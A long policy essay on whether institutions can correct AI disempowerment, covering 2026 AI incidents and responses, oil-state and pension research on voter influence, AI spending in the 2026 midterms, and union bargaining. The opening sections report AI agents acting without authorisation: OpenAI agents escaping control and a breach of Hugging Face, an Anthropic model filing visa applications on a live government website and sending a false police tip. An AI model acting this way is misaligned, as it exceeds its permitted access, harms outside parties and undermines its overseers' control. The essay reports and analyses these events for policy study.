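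Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, had meanwhile opened an investigation into several AI companies.

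On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". The task force has 120 days to report. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

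Voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. That month, several governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding international declaration. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it.

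### What was binding and what lasted

| Response | Date | Legal force | Position by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Binding if passed | In committee |
| First OpenAI training pause | August | None | Over |
| Second OpenAI training pause | September | None | Ended 1 October |
| White House accord | 29 September | None | In place, with no enforcement |
| FTC investigation | By October | Can compel testimony and documents | Open when last reported |
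| Federal practices for incidents | October | None | Published |
| California lawsuit | 16 November | A court could order changes | No ruling |
| Paris call | November | None | Open to new signatories |

Nothing in the table had yet forced a company to change how it trains or tests AI. The two pauses took effect faster than the other responses, but both lapsed, the second after eleven days at most.

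California may have the strongest immediate means of forcing OpenAI to change, because it is suing under general laws on business practices and public nuisance and doesn't have to wait for a new AI statute. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations very differently, but an order to change would matter far more than the fine.

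### How long each step took

The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The first reported training pause came after four weeks, the White House accord after ten and California's lawsuit after almost seventeen. After nineteen weeks, Congress had passed no law in response.

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and Congress passed a law in response in August 1990. On the same schedule, a law responding to the 2026 incidents would pass in December 2027. The lack of a statute so far is therefore only weak evidence against the optimists, though it would be stronger evidence if nothing had passed by 2028.

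The time before disclosure varied much more. Hugging Face went public within a week of the first intrusion. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. The police learned of this in early October and criticised the delay. The visa applications began in May, five months before the public learned of them.

In the simple model of correction, if capacity is fully lost over five years, a six-month lag in concern rules out correction, while a two-month lag would leave some room for it. But the 2026 incidents were discrete acts that left records on other people's computers, and a company looking for such behaviour missed one for two months. A gradual change with no outside victim to complain could go unnoticed for much longer.

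Companies can also control when the public hears about an incident, which weakens the expectation that focusing events will drive reform. An earthquake cannot be hidden, but an accident inside an AI company may reach policymakers and the public only when the company chooses to report it, or never. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public by the time of the lawsuit. Most of these incidents may not have been successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim also raised the concern that policymakers cannot know how many incidents go unreported.

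### Whether this counts as correction

Optimists can point to how little harm it took to get a reaction. Nobody died and few outsiders lost anything, yet within ten weeks OpenAI had twice interrupted some of its most important work, and a president who opposes binding AI rules had gathered six companies to sign safety commitments. "These are our warning shots," said Marius Hobbhahn, a witness at the Senate hearing who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Barnett had criticised Hobbhahn's story in which an AI-made virus is quickly forgotten. Yet senators had invited Hobbhahn to discuss a far smaller harm more than two months after it became public.

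The administration also became somewhat stricter. In September Trump praised "self-policing". By 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads his task force, was considering mandatory reporting and said of companies whose AI hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited the visa applications as a reason. A second incident added pressure while the first was still in the news, which fits the optimists' expectation that repeated harms build support for correction.

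There is some evidence that AI affected votes. Another law firm's article, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This is stronger evidence than polls that only ask whether people are worried, but the question named AI and combined it with data centres, which many voters oppose because of electricity prices. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

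Pessimists can answer that the companies decided most of what happened. OpenAI chose when to pause, what the pause covered and when it had done enough to resume. It announced on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The agent's escape on 20 September came after an earlier round of security improvements. California alleges that OpenAI detected it within minutes but let the run continue for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

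Officials had trouble getting more than the companies offered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the Senate hearing. California accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). But an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

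A company may pause voluntarily because it expects lawsuits, hearings and angry customers, and correcting agents would then deserve part of the credit. But they cannot rely on this pressure, because it might fade before the company solves the problem. It also works only while the company believes that someone could impose something worse than a pause.

### Why Congress had not acted

Congress already had a proposal when the breach occurred. In June, members of both parties had circulated a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Kill Switch Act appeared so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that its sponsors had probably done much of the work beforehand.

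As introduced, the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Birkland raises a similar doubt about whether events hasten policies that address the real problem.

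The president is a larger obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many votes for strong rules at today's level of concern, but that it might be possible for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches.

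If a presidential veto keeps Congress from passing a strong law in 2027, that would be a failure of correction but not an example of the decline that pessimists describe. The veto is an old constraint, so its use is little evidence that AI has weakened anybody. The reasons some senators gave for holding back offer the pessimists more support, because they reflect the competitive pressure in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would leave AI unchecked, because he thought a government that restricts the internet so heavily was unlikely to let rogue agents run free.

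### The kind of harm that makes news

The incidents of 2026 all involved AI systems doing things that nobody had authorised. Most had a date, an outside victim and a company to blame. Gradual disempowerment could advance far even if AI systems do as they are told. If an insurer replaces its claims staff, or a ministry starts approving whatever its software recommends, there is no break-in, and the managers involved may be pleased. The public and policymakers may never all learn of it on the same day. Their quick reaction to a break-in is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a slow loss of influence.

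The incident reports American officials now want would probably miss such a loss too. Hoefer explains that the federal agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Companies can also report near-misses. But when managers hand their department's decisions to an AI system, that is neither a control incident nor a near-miss, however little say people have afterwards.

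Birkland's slides list changes in indicators, such as a rising unemployment rate, as another way besides focusing events for a problem to reach the agenda. COVID-19 developed over months and so fits the usual definition of a focusing event poorly, yet it dominated the attention of Congress and the media. A slow loss of human influence could similarly attract attention if someone regularly published a figure that kept getting worse, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. The pandemic was much easier to measure, though, because people were falling ill and dying.

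Alarm over one AI harm might also spread to other harms, because a legislator who first took an interest in AI after a hack may stay interested when the subject is jobs. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to take up workers' welfare and civil rights as well as rogue agents. In July, the month of the breach, Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund for retraining workers whose jobs AI disrupts. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised investigations that also cover government surveillance and AI in schools.

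However, several of these concerns had their own causes. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot before California did, with complaints about children and dangerous medical advice. Concern about several issues can rise at the same time without one causing another. Issues can also compete, as defence and social programmes did in Wlezien's data.

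People were quicker to limit data centres, which they could see near their homes and on their bills, than uncontrolled AI agents in a distant company's network. In November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. A slow loss of human influence is harder to see than either data centres or rogue agents. But residents who block a data centre to keep their electricity cheap may also slow the automation of work a little, whatever they think of automation.

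## Whether voters keep their influence when the state needs them less

An angry public can force a change of course only if those in power have a reason to care what it thinks. Pessimists about correction say that governments listen to the public mainly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. On that view, people could keep the vote throughout disempowerment and still gradually lose their influence over government.

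Researchers cannot yet observe a state that needs almost none of its people, but they have studied the nearest substitutes, which are oil-funded states and voters who have stopped working.

### Taxes, soldiers and representation

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known historical version of the claim in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers often fought wars that cost more than their own estates brought in, so they needed money and men from subjects who could hide their wealth, refuse to serve or revolt. Taking these by force was expensive, so rulers bargained, and the bargains gave rights to subjects and gave assemblies a say over taxation. In Tilly's account, few rulers wanted representative government, but they conceded parts of it to pay for armies.

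The need for soldiers has already weakened once, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Both remained democracies, but both still needed workers and taxpayers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue in 2024, so the government still depends heavily on people having jobs.

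Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described states without that dependence in *The Rentier State* (1987). A rentier state lives mostly on rent, which is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. Few people help produce the rent, and the government receives most of it directly from foreign buyers. Luciani put the dividing line at about 40 percent of revenue from oil or other foreign sources. A government past that line can hand out jobs and subsidies without asking citizens for much in return. A citizen who dislikes her share then gains more by seeking favours than by demanding a different system.

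Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that states and companies that earn most of their income from AI would gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy, and so would stop investing in them. They expect worse results than oil has produced, because AI would replace people's work as well as their taxes. Their argument closely resembles the one about implicit alignment, but the two are not fully independent, because David Duvenaud read drafts of *The Intelligence Curse*.

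The comparison with oil is imperfect. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies also need customers at home, at least until machines and other companies do most of the buying. A government would usually have to tax AI profits, which would make it depend on a few companies instead of millions of households. Those companies might then gain the bargaining power that taxpayers had in Tilly's account. By Luciani's measure, the United States is still far from such dependence. Taxes on corporate profits across all industries made up about a ninth of federal revenue in 2024.

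### What oil did to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income, earlier level of democracy and some other differences, he found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, both inside and outside the Middle East.

Ross found some support for three explanations. First, low taxes and generous spending may reduce the demand for democracy. Second, oil money can pay for police and soldiers to suppress that demand. Third, oil may let a country grow rich without many of its people moving into the industrial and service jobs where they would gain skills and learn to organise. The third explanation is closest to the worry about AI, which could make a country rich while people leave such jobs.

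Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Comparing one country with another can mislead, because a badly run state may fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. It would then be a dictatorship that depends on oil, even though oil did not cause the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some back to the nineteenth century, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. The countries generally did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

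Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this method assumes oil had the same effect for two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and took far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change in the 1970s, they found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that point, but not before.

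If they are right, oil does little harm unless rulers control the money from it. This makes it look less safe to tax AI companies heavily to fund generous incomes, a popular remedy for AI, because the tax would also give the government a large revenue that doesn't depend on most citizens' cooperation. Davidson's plan to give people capital of their own would leave officials less of the money to spend as they choose, as long as later governments respected the arrangement.

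The oil evidence is weaker on the question that matters most for rich democracies, which is whether voters keep their influence when their government finds a new source of money. Andersen and Ross explain why dictatorships last. Citizens of an established democracy are in a different position because they already have courts, parties and a free press to defend themselves with.

Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested one step of the argument in an experiment with nearly 1,900 people in an Indonesian district. She randomly assigned some people to think of the district's budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those prompted to think about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against politicians in office. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries. However, the experiment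 measured reactions soon after the prompt, and citizens who have paid no tax for twenty years might have found other reasons to watch the government. It is also better evidence about citizens' motivation to monitor officials than about whether officials would respond.

### Why Norway kept its democracy

When Norway found large oil deposits in the North Sea in 1969, it had had parliamentary government for 85 years and women had been able to vote for more than 50. It remained one of the world's most democratic countries. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 a guideline has limited government withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected return. Politicians could drop the guideline, but voters and rival parties would notice.

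The usual explanation is that Norway built its institutions before the oil came. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote in 1997 that "economies shape institutions and, in turn, are shaped by them". Institutions that are already strong may control how the money is used, whereas the money may shape the institutions of a new or weak state. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also remained democratic after they began producing oil or gas.

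Norway shows that democratic institutions can survive a government having a great deal of money that it did not raise from citizens. This is good news for countries that are democratic when AI revenue arrives, and it counts against the idea that a windfall automatically corrupts a state. But the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens. Most adults have jobs and pay high taxes, and the country drafts some of its young people. Whether democratic institutions could also survive most citizens losing their jobs is harder to answer, because this has not happened in any oil state with strong institutions.

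### Retired voters

Retired people are the main counter-example to the claim that influence comes from being needed. Few employers depend on them, they are too old to fight, and many receive far more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Louise Campbell explains how this happened in the United States. Older Americans were once less active in politics than younger ones. As Social Security, the public pension programme, grew more generous, it gave them a steady income, time free from work and a shared interest to defend. Organisations such as AARP, a lobby for older people, could then mobilise them. Poorer pensioners, who depend most on the programme, were especially likely to take political action to defend it, although poor people usually take less part in politics than rich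 ones.

Pensioners' political activity affected policy. When the Reagan administration proposed in 1981 to cut benefits for people who retired early, older voters protested and the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cut. Pensioners successfully defended an income that came from the state, even though they could not strike. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the pessimists' claim, that people who supply nothing the state needs cannot influence it.

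Campbell also compares pensioners with welfare recipients, who qualify for benefits only if they are poor. Welfare recipients depended on the state too, but they were less politically active and much less successful at protecting their benefits. So the political influence of people whom the economy does not need depends partly on how a programme treats them. People would probably defend a universal payment they regard as earned more effectively than a grant for which they have to prove they are poor.

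The example applies only partly to AI. Pensioners have working children and grandchildren who would have to support them if the state did not. Nearly all workers also expect to retire, so a threat to pensions worries them too. And the courts, tax offices and police that make a pension reliable depend on the work of people below retirement age. If almost nobody worked, even more voters would live on state payments, and they could outvote everyone else without allies. But if the government ignored the result, there would be no large group of workers left to strike in their support.

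Whether this matters depends on why politicians obey election results. If they obey mainly because they want to be re-elected and know that courts and officials would remove them if they lost, pensioners are a good guide to what would happen to other voters once the state needed them less. If they obey because soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers would refuse to cooperate with a government that cancelled elections, pensioners have been relying on other people's leverage. Both reasons operate today, and pensioners' successes in elections cannot show which one produced them.

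### How much influence voters had before AI

Some political scientists think ordinary voters had little influence to lose. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used national surveys on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002 to estimate support for each change among people with a middle income and among people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also recorded which interest groups were for or against each change and whether the government adopted it within four years.

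Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but that this relationship almost disappeared after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. On a scale where 1 would mean that policy changes as much as possible with a group's support, the figure was 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Governments adopted about 18 percent of the changes that few affluent people favoured and 45 percent of those that most affluent people favoured.

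Critics focused on how rarely the rich and the middle class disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got what they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the statistical method tends to understate the influence of average citizens when the two groups' views are so similar.

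Gilens and Page may therefore have found less inequality than their headline figures suggest. But even if the critics are right, middle-income voters often got what they wanted because richer people wanted it too. If automation enriched the owners of AI companies while most people lost their wages, the two groups would disagree more often, and ordinary voters could rely less on the rich wanting the same policies.

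The study also counts against the claim that being needed brings influence. From 1981 to 2002, the American economy depended on its workers and the government depended on their taxes. If middle-income people had almost no independent influence even then, being needed was not enough to give them any. Pessimists can reply that being needed protects people from very bad treatment but was never enough to decide ordinary policy, which is close to Duvenaud's view. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that losing economic importance might change everyday politics little until a government had a reason to treat people very badly.

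### AI money in the elections of November 2026

The American elections of 3 November 2026 show how much influence voters have at an early stage of AI disempowerment, when AI companies are already rich enough to spend heavily against them. They cannot show what happens when the state no longer needs voters, because most voters still had jobs or lived with someone who did.

Most of the AI industry's organised spending came through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions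 of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Leading the Future had $125 million from its donors, while Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 candidates it backed for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided. An independent tracker counted $79 million in total spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This is less than the two networks' combined total, and may leave out their other spending, such as on state elections.

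Leading the Future's better record means little, because it mostly supported people who were going to win anyway. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used the same approach. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, calculates that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also largely avoided close races in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, examined federal filings in late October and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to those races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

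| Contest | How AI entered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary in June | Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the state's AI law, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline" | Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Graham |
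| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, appealed to unease about data centres | Brown won |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, did the same | Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott |
| Colorado 8th District, House | Manny Rutinel campaigned on his work on state AI laws, with support from Public First | Rutinel won |
| California, House | Public First backed Scott Wiener, author of a state AI law | Wiener won |
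| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican | Donalds won, having come out in favour of state AI rules |

Voters were even clearer about data centres. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them.

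It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans also lost in places where AI was not much of an issue. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm seats and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democratic candidates in the closest Senate races also raised more money than their opponents, so the results do not show that money had stopped mattering.

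Surveys differ on how important AI was to voters because their questions differ. The exit poll that Crowell & Moring cited suggested that AI and data centres were important to most voters, but Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a panel that only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, which put it last on his list. The two results can both be right if AI was one of several concerns for voters and seldom the main one. Buchanan's respondents still ranked AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. A survey of 1,000 adults in August, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after its researchers allowed for party loyalty and ideology. This correlation doesn't establish that opposition to data centres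 changed how people planned to vote, since some may have turned against data centres because Trump supported them.

Some voters seem to have been reacting to more than electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel as Buchanan that people felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". This is one adviser's impression, but the feeling he describes is close to disempowerment, and candidates had a reason to respond to it.

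The industry's money affected individual careers more than policy. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but Lasher, who beat him, then promised to pursue the same AI rules (Fortune, 2026). Donalds accepted the network's help but disagreed with it on state regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after objections from OpenAI's employees, whom the company still needs.

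A filibuster or a veto can block a law even after its supporters win elections. Friendly relations with a few dozen members in safe seats could therefore matter more to Leading the Future than the race it lost in South Carolina. If Congress passes nothing, the network will have got much of what it paid for despite the voters.

Voters who want stricter rules also rely on part of the AI industry to help fund their side. Half of Public First's money came from Anthropic. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes another group, Guardrails Alliance, which formed in June to oppose the industry's committees. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). That is little compared with either network's budget. If the leading AI companies came to agree on what they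 wanted from Congress, voters who disagreed would have far less money behind them.

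## Whether workers and unions keep their bargaining power

If pensioners owe part of their influence to working people who could refuse to cooperate with the state, that part depends on whether a refusal to work still hurts anyone. A strike succeeds when it costs the employer more than giving in would. AI can lower that cost by doing some of the strikers' work, even if the right to strike and union membership stay the same.

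### What gives a strike its force

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people at $200 a day each. After paying for materials, it takes in $500,000 a day. It spends $200,000 on wages and $200,000 on rent, interest and other costs that continue whether or not anyone works, which leaves a profit of $100,000. If everyone strikes and nothing can replace them, the company has no income and pays no wages, so it loses $200,000 a day, which is $300,000 worse than a normal day. The table shows what changes if AI keeps part of the output going, assuming its running cost is negligible.

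| Output that AI keeps going | Company's result per strike day | Compared with a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$200,000 | −$300,000 |
| 20 percent | −$100,000 | −$200,000 |
| 80 percent | +$200,000 | +$100,000 |

Say the union wants a raise of $20 a day in a contract that covers 1,000 working days. The raise would cost the company $20 million. Without AI, a strike would cost it more than the raise after 67 days. Each worker would gain $20,000 from the raise and lose $200 for every day on strike, so workers can come out ahead if the strike lasts less than 100 days, and the union can outlast the company. When AI covers 20 percent of output, the company can also hold out for 100 days, so the union loses its advantage. At 80 percent, the company earns more during the strike than before it and has no financial reason to settle.

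The company breaks even when AI covers 60 percent of output. Above that level it would also make more money by dismissing everyone, because the workers no longer bring in as much as they cost. An employer that knew AI could cover 80 percent would therefore probably have cut jobs already. Unions in that position would lose members before their strikes began to fail, so a count of failed strikes would miss much of the damage. However, some employers don't know what their AI can do, and a strike might lead them to find out.

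Few workers can go 100 days without pay. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023. The New Republic's *Did the Actors' Union Really Win?* reports that a member of the union's negotiating committee told a strike captain afterwards, "We didn't feel like you guys could hold out any longer."

The example also assumes that 80 percent of the output is worth 80 percent of the money. If AI did 80 percent of the tasks at a port but no ship could unload without the other 20 percent, the people doing those tasks could still shut down the port.

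### Structural and associational power

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two kinds of worker power in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, and associational power comes from organising in unions, parties and similar bodies. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), Beverly Silver divided structural power into marketplace power, which workers have when their skills are scarce or unemployment is low, and workplace power, which they have when stopping their task stops many others. AI that can do the work directly threatens both marketplace and workplace power, but it affects associational power only indirectly.

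A dispute at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in November 2026 shows how much organisation can add to workers' bargaining power. About 250 unarmed guards, who check credentials and patrol terminals, threatened to strike. They make up about 2 percent of their union's workforce at the ports but work at terminals that handle roughly 85 percent of Long Beach's cargo, and employers expected thousands of dockworkers to honour their picket line. *Port workers could strike as union fails to extend contract* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that employers had offered to raise average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two sides reached a tentative deal on the day the contract expired.

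Cameras and software could probably do much of this work, so the guards' own skills don't explain the offer. The guards have bargaining power because workers who are harder to replace would stop work to support them.

In Mohseni's bargaining model, suppliers who could undercut one another keep their leverage if they form a coalition. A union is such a coalition, but it cannot stop a machine from undercutting all its members.

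Sympathy strikes have limits even against human substitutes. In July 2026, dockworkers in Oakland walked out to support strikers at a sugar refinery, which had reportedly hired non-union workers to unload a ship. The terminals had reopened by the next day, according to Chirls in *Walkout by union dockworkers shuts down Oakland terminals*.

Silver's history gives optimists some encouragement. She found that when car companies moved production to escape strong unions, new unions grew up in the places they moved to, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. The new workers were cheaper, but they could stop an assembly line just as the old ones had. AI may break this pattern because it need not bring in a new workforce, apart from the people who build and run data centres, power stations and chip plants.

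### What writers and actors won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI, listed in its *Know Your Rights*. Text written by AI doesn't count as a writer's material, so a studio cannot give a writer an AI-written script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio also cannot require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. These terms protect the pay and credit of the writers a studio hires, but do not themselves require it to hire any.

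In 2026 the Hollywood studios negotiated with the writers again, kept the 2023 AI terms and agreed to put $280 million of new money into the writers' health fund. Mike Schur, who helped negotiate for the writers, had feared that before 2026 the companies "might just go…'we don't need you'" (quoted in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023)).

The guild gained little on AI, however. Studios must now notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can then request a discussion about payment, according to the WGA's summary. The studios made no commitment to pay, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). The writers' priority was healthcare, and work was scarce. John August, one of their chief negotiators, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify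 new contract with studios* (2026) that members first felt relief at avoiding a strike "in the midst of this contraction". The small gain on AI may therefore reflect a weak job market more than any ability of AI to write scripts.

SAG-AFTRA won its first rules on consent and payment for AI copies of performers in 2023, and credited the strike with giving it the leverage. For 2026, it was expected to ask that producers who used a "synthetic", a performer generated by AI and not modelled on a particular person, pay the union what a human would have earned. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after a synthetic actress named Tilly Norwood.

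TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called the payment a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Under the agreement the union and studios reached instead, producers may give a synthetic performer a role that a person could play only if it adds "significant additional value". Producers must first notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator and seek damages. The contract doesn't define that phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. Chuck Slavin, a background actor, objected that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers" (the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* (2026)). Of the members who voted,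 91 percent approved the deal.

The studios' refusal resembles Collingridge's dilemma about controlling new technology. Unions have the most leverage over a technology before employers can use it, but at that stage employers can decline to discuss it because nobody is using it. Once it is in use, the union may have less leverage.

One new clause bars producers from using a digital replica of a performer to replace that performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. It would stop a studio from finishing a film with copies of striking performers. But unions usually strike after a contract has expired, so the two sides might dispute whether the clause still applied. The clause also would not cover synthetic performers, since they are not replicas of real people.

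### What dockworkers won

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days at ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. They returned to work after employers agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take top hourly pay from $39 to $63, but the two sides had not yet settled the question of automation (Fortune, 2025).

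The longshore contract concluded in early 2025 lets ports introduce new technology if they hire new workers and do not fully automate. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that each crane in the container yard needs at least one union worker, nobody may remotely operate the cranes that unload ships, and employers may not use AI for clerical work. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract.

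These are much tighter limits than the writers or actors obtained. A port strike quickly disrupts other businesses, and ports are hard to replace, whereas studios can keep releasing finished films for months during a strike. The dockworkers also had help from President Trump, and the ILA called his support for its position on automation a "major boost". Some of their apparent structural power therefore came from the support of one politician, who could withdraw it.

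Enforcing the contract has been harder. In Norfolk, Virginia, a terminal operator installed automated cranes without consulting the ILA. The union sued the Virginia Port Authority, the state agency that owns the operator. The agency argued that it was not bound by the contract because it did not employ the dockworkers. A federal judge acknowledged that installing the cranes had broken the contract but dismissed the suit in early 2026, mostly on technical grounds. The union can file again (Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

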